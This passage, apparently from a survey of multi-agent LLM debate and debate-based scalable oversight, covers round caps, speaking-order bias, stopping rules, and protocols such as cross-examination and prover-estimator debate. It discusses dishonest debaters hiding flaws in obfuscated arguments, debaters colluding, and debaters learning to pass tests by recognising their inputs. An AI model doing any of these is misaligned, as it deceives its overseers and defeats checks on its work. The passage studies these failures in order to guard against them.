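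The round limit should also take computation into account. Three rounds among three agents require nine replies beyond the first answers. Across the 6,525 debates, that is about 106 extra replies for each additional correct answer. An operator might accept this, but a vote over more independent answers could use less computation.

Ties can distort the ratio. In Li and colleagues' later runs, which counted ties as undecided, R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 87 correct majorities on MMLU-Pro and repaired only 42 wrong ones. Accuracy was still 47.2% both before and after, because the debates also turned 45 ties into right answers. A break-even ratio should count these ties as corrections. Leaving them out gives a ratio of about 0.5 here, which makes freezing look like a clear improvement, while including them gives exactly 1.

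### Gates that freeze only some debates

An operator who doesn't want to freeze every debate might freeze only those that seem to be going wrong. Li and colleagues call a rule for doing this a *gate*. Their simplest gate returns the Round 0 majority answer if the majority has changed by Round 1. A second gate applies a simple cut-off to what happens in Round 1. The cut-off is learned from the debates of all models but one, then tested on the model left out.

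On a set of 1,255 debates with many collapses, the two gates added 18 and 17 correct answers. All 129 collapses came from the four Qwen models whose replies mostly stopped before a final answer. Nearly all of the gain disappeared in the rerun with thinking mode off. The table lists collapses prevented, corrections lost and the net result.

| Policy | Original set | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze if the majority changed in Round 1 | 74 − 56 = +18 | 16 − 17 = −1 |
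| Learned Round 1 rule | 59 − 42 = +17 | 12 − 9 = +3 |
| Freeze every debate | 129 − 97 = +32 | 22 − 23 = −1 |

Even on the original set, the gates did worse than freezing everything. They seemed to work because those debates did more harm than good, so almost any rule that blocked them would have helped.

Another gate is applied before the debate starts. It converts the agents' scores on the screen that challenges each model's answers into an estimated risk of collapse, and freezes the debate if the risk is above a threshold. Li and colleagues tuned the threshold on three models and tested it on a fourth, rotating through all four. No threshold low enough to freeze any debates improved results on the training models, so they chose one that the risk estimates never reached, and the gate never froze a debate. Tuning the threshold on the test model itself, which an operator couldn't do in practice,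 would have gained at most 0.15 percentage points.

Collapses were partly predictable. Adding data from Round 1 to the information available beforehand raised the AUC for predicting a collapse from 0.669 to 0.768. But the signs that precede collapses also precede corrections, so a gate that acts on them blocks both. If a gate were chosen only for the number of collapses it prevents, it would freeze every debate.

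### Longer discussions in other studies

Other experiments have found little benefit from extra rounds. In debates judged by models, Kenton and colleagues (2024) saw no significant benefit from extra turns. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) tried one to five rounds with a pair of small models, Llama-3 and Gemma-2, and got its best final accuracy, 79.7%, after one round. Llama-3 became less accurate in the longer debates, mainly because it fell into loops where the discussion stopped making progress. *Reading the Room* (2026), which puts a newcomer agent among established ones, found no significant change in accuracy with more rounds and settled on three because gains were roughly flat after that.

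Extra rounds should be more likely to help on the logic puzzles that Wu and colleagues used, since one wrong role can spoil the deductions that follow. A second pass through all the characters raised the share of correct roles by an estimated 1.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.5. That result is compatible both with no effect and with a useful gain of almost five points.

*Stay Focused* (2025) uses the term *problem drift* for a decline in performance as a debate goes on. Drift appeared in all ten datasets studied, from 7% of debates on StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer) to 89% on ETPC (a paraphrasing task). Simple tasks and tasks that ask for free text were affected most. Agents have little to fix in a sentence that already reads well, and another round of suggestions can easily make it worse.

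Some debates drifted and later recovered, so stopping at the first sign of decline would sometimes keep a mistake that the agents would have corrected. A method that detected drift and gave the agents feedback reduced drift by 30.6% for weaker agents. A tight cap on rounds seems sensible for rewriting and similar work, but judging by the StrategyQA figure, there is much less reason for one on questions with a definite answer.

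### Speaking order

The order in which agents speak can matter more than an extra round. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), ten agents answered a question, read one another's replies and revised once. All agents revised at the same time, so "speaking last" meant having one's reply appear last in the text the others read.

The researchers compared four orders: fixed, random, right answers first ("truth first") and right answers last ("truth last"). Truth last was the most accurate in 20 repeated trials with two small Qwen models, and truth first lowered accuracy. Fixed and random orders performed about equally. The table gives accuracy in per cent on a logical deduction test, with a self-consistency vote for comparison.

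| Model | Vote | Debate, fixed order | Right answers last | Most common answer last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.4 | 87.2 | 90.4 | 89.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.0 | 41.2 | 64.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2 | 70.4 | 81.8 | 72.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 86.8 | 76.0 | 89.6 | 85.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

Putting the right answers last, or "truth last", requires already knowing them, so it can measure the bias but can't be used to solve problems. For Qwen2.5-3B, rearranging the same replies changed accuracy by an alarming 22.8 points. Truth last kept its advantage when the researchers extended debates to as many as six rounds, so the extra rounds did not cancel out the effect of order.

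The last column shows a version that needs no answer key. It counts how many other agents share each agent's answer and sorts the agents by that count, with the most widely shared answer last. The gains were mostly small, and two of the five models in the table still did worse than a simple vote. This order is also risky, because if the majority is wrong, it puts the wrong answer where it has the most influence. Accuracy alone doesn't measure how often that causes a collapse.

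In a further test on three questions, Zhang and colleagues gave a model 40 replies for one answer, followed by replies for the opposite answer. About 20 of the later replies were enough to change the outcome half the time. Shuffling the replies separately for each reader in each round at least stops the same agent from always having the advantage of coming last. Du and colleagues' framework keeps the replies in a fixed order by default.

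Judged debates have a similar problem, because any turn limit lets one side speak last and make a claim the other can't answer. Besides swapping the speaking order between debates, it may help to bar new claims from the last turn or have both sides write their closing statements at the same time.

### Rules for stopping early

Adaptive rules decide after each round whether to continue. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) describes one that can also hand the question to a person:

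1. **Debate for one round.** The agents read one another's replies and revise.
2. **Summarise the debate so far as a set of numbers.** An operator might use, for example, how many agents agree and how many have changed their answers.
3. **Look up similar debates.** The rule finds past debates with known answers whose summaries were close to this one. From these it calculates *L*, a cautious lower estimate of the chance that the panel is right.
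4. **Act, continue or defer.** If *L* is at least 1 − α, the system acts on the answer. If not, it runs another round, and when no rounds are left it sends the question to a person.

The operator first chooses β, the largest acceptable chance that the system acts and is wrong. The rule then subtracts allowances for errors in its estimates to get α. With β at 10% and allowances totaling 4 percentage points, α is 6%, so the system may act only when *L* reaches 94%.

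That takes a lot of data. The paper builds on Hoeffding's inequality, which in its basic form gives

*L* = share of similar debates that ended right − √(ln(1/*d*) / 2*k*)

where *k* is the number of similar debates and *d* is the accepted chance that this estimate is too high. With *d* at 1%, *L* can't reach 94% with fewer than 640 similar debates, even if every one of them ended right. If the operator accepted a β of 25%, with the same allowances, 53 would do. The guarantee also assumes that debates with similar summaries are about equally reliable. A summary based only on agreement would put right and wrong unanimous panels together.

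The guarantee limits wrong actions as a share of all questions. If the system acted on only one question in five, half of those actions could be wrong and the total would still be 10%. Operators should also track the error rate among the answers they accept.

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) proposes a simpler rule for saving money. After each round, a judge model scores the agents' agreement from 0 to 1. A statistical test adds up the evidence from these scores and stops the debate once the evidence is strong enough. According to the paper, this does not improve answers by itself, and a collapsed panel can also pass the test.

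*Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a model to decide when a debate should stop and to choose the final answer. With Llama-3.1-8B debaters, the moderator scored 2.0 to 10.0 points higher on five tests when it chose each debate's length than when every debate ran for three rounds. When it chose only the stopping point and a majority vote picked the answer, accuracy was 3.6 to 6.4 points below the full system. Much of the benefit therefore depended on the moderator's ability to recognise a good answer, and a stopping rule combined with an ordinary vote may bring much less.

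### Why some questions need more turns

Theory gives the strongest reason not to set one low limit for everything. Irving and colleagues compare judged debates to levels of difficulty in complexity theory, assuming perfect debaters and a judge who can do only a limited amount of checking:

- With no statements, the judge can settle only what it could work out alone.
- With one statement, it can also settle questions whose solution is easy to check once somebody supplies it, such as a completed sudoku. These questions form the class NP.
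- With two, it can settle whether some first statement holds up against every possible reply.
- Each further statement adds another level of claim and reply. If the number of turns may grow with the size of the question (as a polynomial), debate reaches a much larger class called PSPACE.

In chess, a debate over whether White can force checkmate in two moves takes three turns. One debater gives White's first move, the other picks Black's best reply, and the first gives the mating move. If the debate stops after one turn, the judge has to work out the reply and the mate. Any fixed limit, whether three turns or thirty, excludes some questions that a longer debate could settle, unless the polynomial hierarchy has fewer levels than most mathematicians believe.

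Real debaters make mistakes, so extra turns will help less than they could in theory. But the experiments that found no benefit from extra turns mostly used questions that a model can answer in a few paragraphs. Their results are weak evidence about a long proof or a plan with many contingencies, where an objection may need several replies. A high turn limit also doesn't have to give the judge more to read, if the judge can query only the disputed step in the transcript.

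### Setting the cap on one's own questions

An operator can compare every possible cap from a single set of debates, as long as the system saves the answers after each round.

1. **Choose the weights first.** Estimate the damage from a collapse and from an error that debate would have fixed, including how likely a person is to catch each. Without a clear reason for a difference, use equal weights. Choosing them after seeing the results makes it easy to justify any cap.
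2. **Run the longest debate worth paying for.** Use a few hundred questions with known answers, shuffle the order of replies, and don't tell the agents which round is the last.
3. **Fill in a transition table for each cap.** Compare Round 0 with Round 1, then with Round 2, and so on. Count ties separately and include those that became right answers among the gains.
4. **Calculate the weighted result.** Multiply the corrections and collapses by their weights, subtract, and then subtract the cost of the extra rounds in the same units.

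In this invented example, a panel starts with 280 of 400 answers right and has no ties. The last three columns give corrections minus weighted collapses and leave out computing costs.

| Cap | Corrections | Collapses | Equal weights | Collapse counts double | Collapse counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One round | 24 | 10 | +14 | +4 | −6 |
| Two rounds | 30 | 14 | +16 | +2 | −12 |
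| Three rounds | 32 | 19 | +13 | −6 | −25 |

With equal weights, two rounds come out ahead by only two questions, which is well within chance. One round is the better choice because it takes less compute. It is also the best cap if a collapse counts double. If a collapse counts triple, the panel should vote without debating.

5. **Confirm the choice on new questions.** The best cap on one set will look slightly better than it is. If another cap does about as well on the new set, take the shorter one.
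6. **Test any gate or stopping rule against fixed caps.** Replay it on debates that played no part in tuning it, and include "no debate" and "always run to the end" among the alternatives. A rule that can't beat both isn't worth the trouble.

In judged debates, cutting off saved transcripts to test shorter limits can mislead, because a debater may use a turn differently when told it is the last. It is safer to run separate debates at each limit, give both sides the same number of turns, and record the judge's verdicts. The test questions should include some on which the first rebuttal is misleading and the honest side needs another turn to answer it. Without them, a short limit will look better than it is.

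## How a debate can narrow a question to one step that an oracle checks

A judge can find out that a calculation is wrong without following all of it. One debater writes out every step, the other names one step as false, and the judge checks only that step. This procedure, called *cross-examination*, suits a hard oracle well because one step is often small enough for a calculator or a test run to check.

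### One debater writes and the other points

Suppose Alice adds up an invoice with eight items: 12, 30, 7, 25, 18, 9, 40 and 16. She claims that the total is 167, and Bob says it isn't.

1. Alice writes down every step. She adds the items in pairs to get 42, 32, 27 and 56. She adds those in pairs to get 74 and 93, and then adds 74 and 93 to get 167.
2. Bob names one step whose result doesn't follow from the numbers that went into it. He picks 27 + 56 = 93.
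3. The judge checks that step alone. The sum of 27 and 56 is 83, so Alice loses.

If Bob had pointed to the final addition, he would have lost, because 74 + 93 is 167. The judge never adds up the invoice and doesn't learn that the right total is 157. On a yes-or-no question, defeating one answer supports the other only if a debater with the right answer would have written a calculation without mistakes.

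### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how many bits (ones and zeros) the judge has to read, a number they call *debate query complexity*. They treat the calculation as a circuit of simple logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one. Alice claims that the circuit's output is 0 and writes down the value of every gate. Bob then names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice, Alice's value for that gate and the gate's two inputs, which takes at most

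log<sub>2</sub>(size) + 3 bits

where *size* is the number of gates. A circuit of 1,048,576 gates has 2<sup>20</sup> of them, so Bob needs 20 bits to name one. The gate's value takes one more bit and its inputs take two, for a total of 23. Doubling the circuit adds one bit, and a circuit of about a billion gates needs 33.

The debaters could instead start at the output and work backwards, taking turns choosing which input to follow until they reach a bit of the original question. The judge then reads one bit for each level of the circuit, plus one. If the 1,048,576 gates form 1,024 levels, the judge reads 1,025 bits instead of 23. But the debaters write only 1,024 bits in total, while in cross-examination Alice writes more than a million.

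The main theorem extends the result from circuits to debates. For any problem in PSPACE, the class that debates of polynomial length can settle, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. The converse also holds if the judge is given a fixed advice string for each question length, so the exact class is PSPACE/poly. The proof uses cross-examination a second time. The debaters hold the original debate, Alice writes out each step the judge would have taken to decide it, and Bob names a false step.

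Reading about 20 bits is the minimum for a million-bit question in which every bit matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that it is enough for any question of that length, however complex. That is too strong, because their own bound would be about 63 bits if the original judge's work took a circuit with as many gates as the cube of the question's length. Both figures are tiny compared with a million.

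The theorem limits how much the judge reads, but the debaters may still have to write and check an enormous amount. The theorem also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. The paper lists tests with real language models as an open problem.

### Steps that need human judgement

A logic gate follows a fixed rule, but a step in a real argument may depend on whether a study has a serious flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* covers arguments of this kind by letting a step ask the human-judgement oracle. It sets different limits for each party, for an argument of *T* steps:

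| Party | Computing time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater | Slightly more than proportional to *T* | None during the debate, because the debater predicts what people would say |
| Dishonest debater | Unlimited | The same |
| Judge | Proportional to the length of one question, times the logarithm of *T* | A fixed number, however large *T* is |

"Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater and the judge both need only limited computing time. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the judge has to ask a person at most one question. One debater, Alice, writes out the argument, the other, Bob, names a step, and a person checks that step.

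The protocol comes with two promises:

- *Completeness*: if Alice's claim is true and she argues honestly, she wins with at least a stated probability, whatever Bob does.
- *Soundness*: if her claim is false and Bob argues honestly, she wins with at most a stated, lower probability, whatever she does.

When human answers are fixed, these probabilities are 1 and 0. But people disagree, so a second version has Alice predict the share of people who would say yes at each step. In the paper's example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study because of a flaw in its method and estimates that 75% of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

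In this version, an honest Alice with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, and a dishonest Alice with a false one wins at most 40%. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable. If the right side wins each debate exactly 60% of the time, the majority verdict of about 130 independent debates is right 99% of the time.

The guarantee also depends on how much small changes in human opinion affect the conclusion. Suppose a shift of one percentage point in the answers to every question can change the probability of the conclusion by at most *K* points. The number of human answers the judge needs then grows with *K*<sup>2</sup> and doesn't depend on the length of the argument.

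The number of answers needed doesn't grow, but it can still be very large. With *K* = 1, the constants in the published proof require about 20 million answers to the disputed question, because the judge has to detect errors of about a sixth of a percentage point. A practical system would use far fewer answers. About 400 raters are enough to estimate the share to within five percentage points, but the theorem no longer applies at that precision.

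### Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

Doubly-efficient debate works only if Alice can write out the whole argument in steps that people could check. For a large piece of software, that would mean documentation showing why every part works. *Recursive debate* is meant to avoid this. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims, Bob picks the one he thinks is false, Alice splits that one, and so on until a person can judge the remaining subclaim. The debaters write out only one branch of the argument, but Bob has to know which branch to follow.

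A dishonest debater can exploit this with an *obfuscated argument*, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime. She supports this with three subclaims, that it has no factor from 2 to 31, none from 32 to 61, and none from 62 to 92. (She can stop at 92 because a number that isn't prime always has a factor from 2 to its square root.) The third subclaim is false because 8,633 = 89 × 97, which Bob can discover with a pocket calculator.

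Suppose Alice claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and makes a separate subclaim that each range contains no factor. Quick tests can show that the number isn't prime without revealing a factor. For some numbers of this size, both debaters may then be certain that one of her subclaims is false but have no practical way to tell which. If only one range contains a factor, a judge who checks a range at random will find her subclaim true 99.9% of the time.

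An honest argument with 1,000 true steps looks almost the same to the judge as a false one. A dishonest Bob can claim that the honest argument contains a mistake he can't locate, which is also what an honest Bob says about the false argument.

Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after experiments with human debaters and judges. They use a similar example about factors but don't think it would cause trouble in practice, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. Their physics debates worried them more, because they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string.

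A debater can use Barnes and Christiano's method without knowing where the flaw is. The debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then repeats this with other subclaims. If the answer is wrong, some of these will almost certainly be false, but each sounds like something an honest debater might say. Barnes and Christiano give examples but no success rate, so it is unclear how often this would fool a judge.

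They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only when a random search would probably find a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument must therefore be small, or robust enough that only a large number of errors would make it wrong. The two protocols below make this idea of robustness precise.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Alice, the *prover*, breaks the claim into parts. Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then has to show where his estimates are wrong, so Bob no longer has to find the flaw.

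1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random draw picks one of these combinations, and an agreed rule works out what it implies for the original claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
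5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate repeats from step 2 with Bob's probability for it.
6. In the last round, the human-judgement oracle answers the remaining question, and Alice gains or loses according to how Bob's estimate compares with that answer.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. In the example of the number that isn't prime, the possible factors are split into ten ranges, and one range contains a factor. Bob can consistently say that the number has no chance of being prime, that exactly one of Alice's ten subclaims is false, and that each is 90% likely to be true. If Alice picks a subclaim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. She can expect to gain only if she knows more than Bob about where the factor is.

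The same estimates could help a dishonest Bob. Suppose the number is prime and all ten subclaims are true. If Bob gives the same figures as before, he is wrong by 100 percentage points about the number but by only 10 about any subclaim. Alice can prove him wrong on a subclaim, but his penalty is small even though his lie about the number is large.

The protocol therefore promises success only for arguments that are stable. If each subclaim's truth value is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer they jointly imply must be wrong with probability at most

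ρ × ε

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose 60 of 90 studies support a drug, and the claim is that a majority do. Overturning it takes errors in at least 15 of the 60, or a quarter of them, so ρ is 4. The argument about the ten ranges has a ρ of 10, because one error is enough to overturn it.

The available reward grows by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest Alice can make up early losses when Bob's estimates are finally checked against human judgement. If she knows the answers to all her subclaims and has a stable argument, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, where *d* is the depth of the breakdown. If she is dishonest, a Bob with somewhat more computing power can keep her average reward below that level. This second guarantee holds whether or not her argument is stable, so instability doesn't help false claims, although a true claim that has only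 unstable arguments may lose.

The soundness guarantee is an average over many questions and may not hold for any particular one. Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so the paper recommends several training updates to Bob for each one to Alice. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and impractically large for 90 studies, so a real debate would have to group the studies into small batches, which might change how stable the argument is.

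The paper reports no experiments with language models. Its main theorem contained an error, caused by a wrong definition of stability, until a revision in July 2026. This section gives the revised definition.

### Choosing where to look at random

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, offer a simpler protocol for the same class of problems:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Her answers have to imply her claim under the agreed rule, or she loses.
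2. Bob measures how sensitive the claim is to errors in her answers. If ρ is above the limit, Alice loses.
3. Bob picks one subclaim at random, with weights that come from the same measurement, and the debate continues with that subclaim.
4. At the bottom level, the human-judgement oracle answers the remaining question. Alice wins if her answer matches.

Bob gives each subclaim a nonnegative weight *t* so that any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest possible sum over all the subclaims. This sum is ρ, also called the *fractional block sensitivity*. Bob then picks each subclaim with probability *t*/ρ. If Alice's claim is false, her errors have a total weight of at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

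In the drug example, each of the 60 supporting studies gets a weight of 1/15, and the others get 0. The weights of any 15 supporting studies add up to 1, and the weights of all 60 add up to 4. Bob therefore picks a supporting study at random and has at least a one-in-four chance of picking an error. He can do this without knowing anything about the studies, as long as he understands how the argument fits together.

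| | Prover-estimator debate | Li, Xun and colleagues' protocol |
|---|---|---|
| The guarantee covers | An average over many questions | Every question |
| Bob has to | Give probabilities that Alice can't improve on | Measure sensitivity and pick at random |
| Honest play is the best choice | For Alice, if Bob responds well to her strategy | For each debater, whatever the other does |

A single debate is still weak evidence. With ρ = 4 at each of three levels, a dishonest Alice could win up to 63 out of 64 debates over a false claim. Catching her with 99% probability could take 293 debates, each with one question to a person. That is still far fewer than the 729,000 questions needed to check everything if every claim split into 90 subclaims.

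Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only question the human-judgement oracle, without examining how people reach their answers. On an argument with this sensitivity at every level, finding the flaw takes at least on the order of ρ<sup>*d*</sup> questions, which is why they call the protocol *instance-optimal*. The method stops being useful when ρ is large. If 50 of 99 studies support a claim, one error overturns the majority, and Bob may have to check all 50, while a proof with 1,000 necessary steps has a ρ of 1,000.

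### When the assumptions fail

All these guarantees assume that the oracle answers correctly. This assumption matters more here than in an ordinary debate, because one answer can decide the result and the debaters influence which question the oracle gets. A human judge who would assess 99.9% of the steps correctly in an argument of 1,048,576 steps would still be wrong about roughly 1,000 of them. If Bob can predict which ones, he can name a true step that the judge will call false, and an honest Alice loses. Asking again helps with random errors, but not with a mistake the judge makes every time.

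If most raters have the same misconception about a study, Alice can perfectly predict what share of them will say yes and still reach a false conclusion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* leaves open how to handle an oracle that is wrong about some questions.

In the protocol that Li, Xun and colleagues propose, an operator could have a trusted program make Bob's random choice so that Bob couldn't steer the debate towards a question the judge gets wrong. Alice could still design her subclaims to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

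The question also has to break into steps that a judge can check. An expert may be right because of long experience but have no argument that a layperson could follow step by step. A debater in that position can lose despite having the right answer. In the physics debates, honest arguments had about 30 claims each, even with less than half of each argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim for the honest side to win, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable.

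Even when every subclaim is true, the rule for combining them can be wrong. For example, 60 of 90 published studies may support a drug, but that majority is misleading if companies left many unsuccessful trials unpublished, and checking individual studies won't reveal this. Barnes and Christiano let debaters dispute whether the subclaims support the answer, as well as whether each subclaim is true. The judge then has to settle that dispute, which may be nearly as hard as the original question.

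The steps also need stable meanings, because a debater can use a word in one sense early and another later. Barnes and Christiano address this with an older form of cross-examination. The system saves a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the debaters later disputed, so it can't choose a definition to suit that dispute.

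Finally, ordinary cross-examination assumes that an honest Bob can find the error. If he can't, he has to guess, and a guess will almost certainly miss one false step among a million. If he finds the error in four out of five debates, a dishonest Alice wins the other fifth. She also wins if Bob colludes with her by finding the error and keeping quiet.

An honest Alice must also be extremely reliable. If she gets 99.999% of steps right, she will make about ten mistakes in an argument of 1,048,576 steps, and Bob needs only one of them to win. Language models make mistakes, so a protocol for very long arguments would need to let Alice correct a harmless slip without letting her rewrite a dishonest argument.

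### What a hard oracle covers

By construction, a hard oracle gives correct answers to the questions it covers. A working calculator gives 83 for 27 + 56 whichever debater asks, because the rules of arithmetic define both the question and the check. Bob therefore can't find an addition that the calculator gets wrong.

The calculator can't check whether Alice copied the items correctly or whether the customer owes the money. Someone still has to judge those steps. If 990 steps of an argument are arithmetic and ten depend on human judgement, a dishonest Alice will put her false step among the ten. The argument is then only as reliable as the judge's answers to those ten questions, even though the calculator can check 99% of the steps.

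A hard oracle can also make cross-examination unnecessary. A computer can check all seven additions in the invoice in less time than Bob needs to choose one. Naming a single step saves more when each check takes a lot of time or expertise, such as an hour-long test or an expert's review.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters in future protocols might give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This division makes sense because one error can overturn a long proof, and a proof checker can examine every step.

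## Using tests, proof checkers and verified quotations in a debate

Most practical checks can answer only part of a question, so an operator needs to know which part each check answers before designing a debate that relies on it.

| Check | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running code on one input | What the program does with that input | What it should do, and what it does with other inputs |
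| Unit tests | Whether the program gives the expected result in each listed case | Cases missing from the list, and whether the expected results are right |
| Proof checker | Whether each step of a formal proof follows from the stated rules and assumptions | Whether the formal statement means the same as the original question |
| Calculator | The result of a calculation | Whether it is the right calculation |
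| Exact-match quotation check | Whether the quoted words appear in the source | Whether the source is right, and whether the quotation leaves out something important |

In the concert debate, a calculator would have confirmed that 80% of 48 is 38.4, and the answer would still have been wrong. Similarly, a misleading quotation can pass a check. If a contract says "The supplier may terminate only after 90 days' notice", a debater can quote "The supplier may terminate" and pass, despite omitting the notice requirement. With formal proofs, errors can arise when a claim is translated into a formal statement. In Lean, a widely used proof language, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, so a formal statement may be provable even though the intended claim is false.

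For some checks, only one of the two possible verdicts is conclusive. A program that fails a sound test is wrong, but a program can pass and still fail in cases the test doesn't cover. If a proof checker accepts a proof, the formal statement is established, but a rejected proof may need only a small repair.

Refuting a step doesn't always refute the answer either. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, report that in pilot debates about maths problems, models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense, even on recent olympiad problems they were unlikely to have memorised. A calculator could have exposed a bad step, but the judge had to rule on the final answer, which was still correct.

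### Checks during the debate and checks only for scoring

Many debate experiments use programming tasks that come with tests, but often nobody in the debate can run the tests. The researchers use them afterwards to check whether the judge was right. Such experiments measure how debate works without a hard oracle.

The weak-judge experiments on code were of this kind. In one debate, the critic pointed out that a program's formula was right for every *n* above 0 but wrong for *n* = 0. The judge drew up a table of checks, wrongly claimed that the code had a special rule for zero, and confidently rejected the objection. Running the program on 0 would have printed 4 and shown that there was no such rule.

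An automatic test also doesn't depend on whether the judge checks. In the pairing that produced this mistake, Elasky and colleagues found that the share of the judge's correct verdicts backed by its own checking fell from 82% without a critic to 31% with one.

Elasky and Nakasako found a worse failure in a separate study of programming tasks. GPT-5-mini played both debaters, and GPT-5-nano was the judge, with the option of ruling that both programs were wrong. When both were wrong, the judge ruled correctly 62% of the time if each debater had defended its program separately, but only 11% of the time if the debaters had argued with each other. Both programs had failed the researchers' tests, but the judge wasn't given the results.

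### When sampling and checking is enough

If the oracle can check a whole answer, the obvious alternative to debate is to collect several answers and check each one. When each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A perfect check closes the oracle gap because it needs only one right answer among the samples. If each answer is right 40% of the time, three samples with such a check succeed 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4% of the time. A majority vote over the same three answers would be right only 35.2% of the time if the wrong answers agree with one another.

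Three agents debating for three rounds use about as much compute as 23 independent answers, by the earlier estimate. If each answer has a 40% chance of being right, at least one of the 23 would be right more than 99.99% of the time.

Real attempts are less independent than that. Suppose a model solves half the questions 80% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average is still 40%, but three samples with a perfect check succeed only 49.6% of the time, and more samples cannot raise that above 50%. Debate could help with the hard half if an objection led an agent to an answer it would not have found alone. But a single model can also read the output of a failed test and try again. A debate with a complete oracle therefore has to beat two methods that use less compute, sampling with a check and having one model revise its work after each failure.

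Debate has a clearer role when the oracle can check only parts of an answer and someone has to choose which part. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, far too many to test. If it fails on one input in a million, 1,000 random tests will find a failure about 0.1% of the time. A critic who has read the code may immediately name an input that fails. This resembles cross-examination but gives a weaker guarantee, because passing the chosen test removes only one objection.

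In one of the code debates, for example, the task was to build a tree from *n* nodes so that the sizes of its subtrees added up to *s*. (A node's subtree is the node itself and everything below it.) The program rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*, although the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the supplied examples and accepted the program. When a critic gave it the case *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, the judge worked through the case and rejected the program. No tree has that total, because three nodes can form only a chain, with sizes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, or a star, with sizes 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

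The judge did this by reasoning, but a computer could have run the test. It could probably have found the test too, since a script trying every pair of small numbers would have reached 3 and 3 almost at once. A critic is more useful when failures are rare or each test is slow.

### Tests that accept wrong answers or reject right ones

A hard oracle can't be persuaded, but the people who set it up can make mistakes. If *t* is the share of right answers that pass a check and *f* is the share of wrong answers that pass, the chance that a passing answer is right is

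*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

*p* is 40% throughout the table. In the last three columns, the system tries up to three independent answers and accepts the first that passes. All figures are percentages.

| Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Chance that a passing answer is right | Accepts a right answer | Accepts a wrong answer | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 78.4 | 0 | 21.6 |
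| 100 | 20 | 76.9 | 68.4 | 20.5 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 60 | 52.6 | 51.9 | 46.7 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 0 | 100 | 48.8 | 0 | 51.2 |

If 20% of wrong answers pass, a passing answer is right about 77% of the time. More sampling doesn't raise that rate. With a thousand tries, some answer would almost certainly pass, but the accepted answer would still be wrong about 23% of the time.

The third row shows what could happen if debaters learn to exploit the tests. A debater rewarded for passing may learn which cases the tests leave out, or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected results. If wrong answers pass 60% of the time, a passing answer is right only about 53% of the time. An operator would see the pass rate for single answers rise from 52% to 76% and might mistake this for progress.

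A critic can help catch wrong programs by proposing new tests. Suppose 40% of programs are right and all of the right ones pass the original tests, but 20% of the wrong ones pass too. If the critic's new tests reject half of the wrong programs that passed and none of the right ones, only 10% of wrong programs survive, and the chance that a surviving program is right rises from 77% to 87%.

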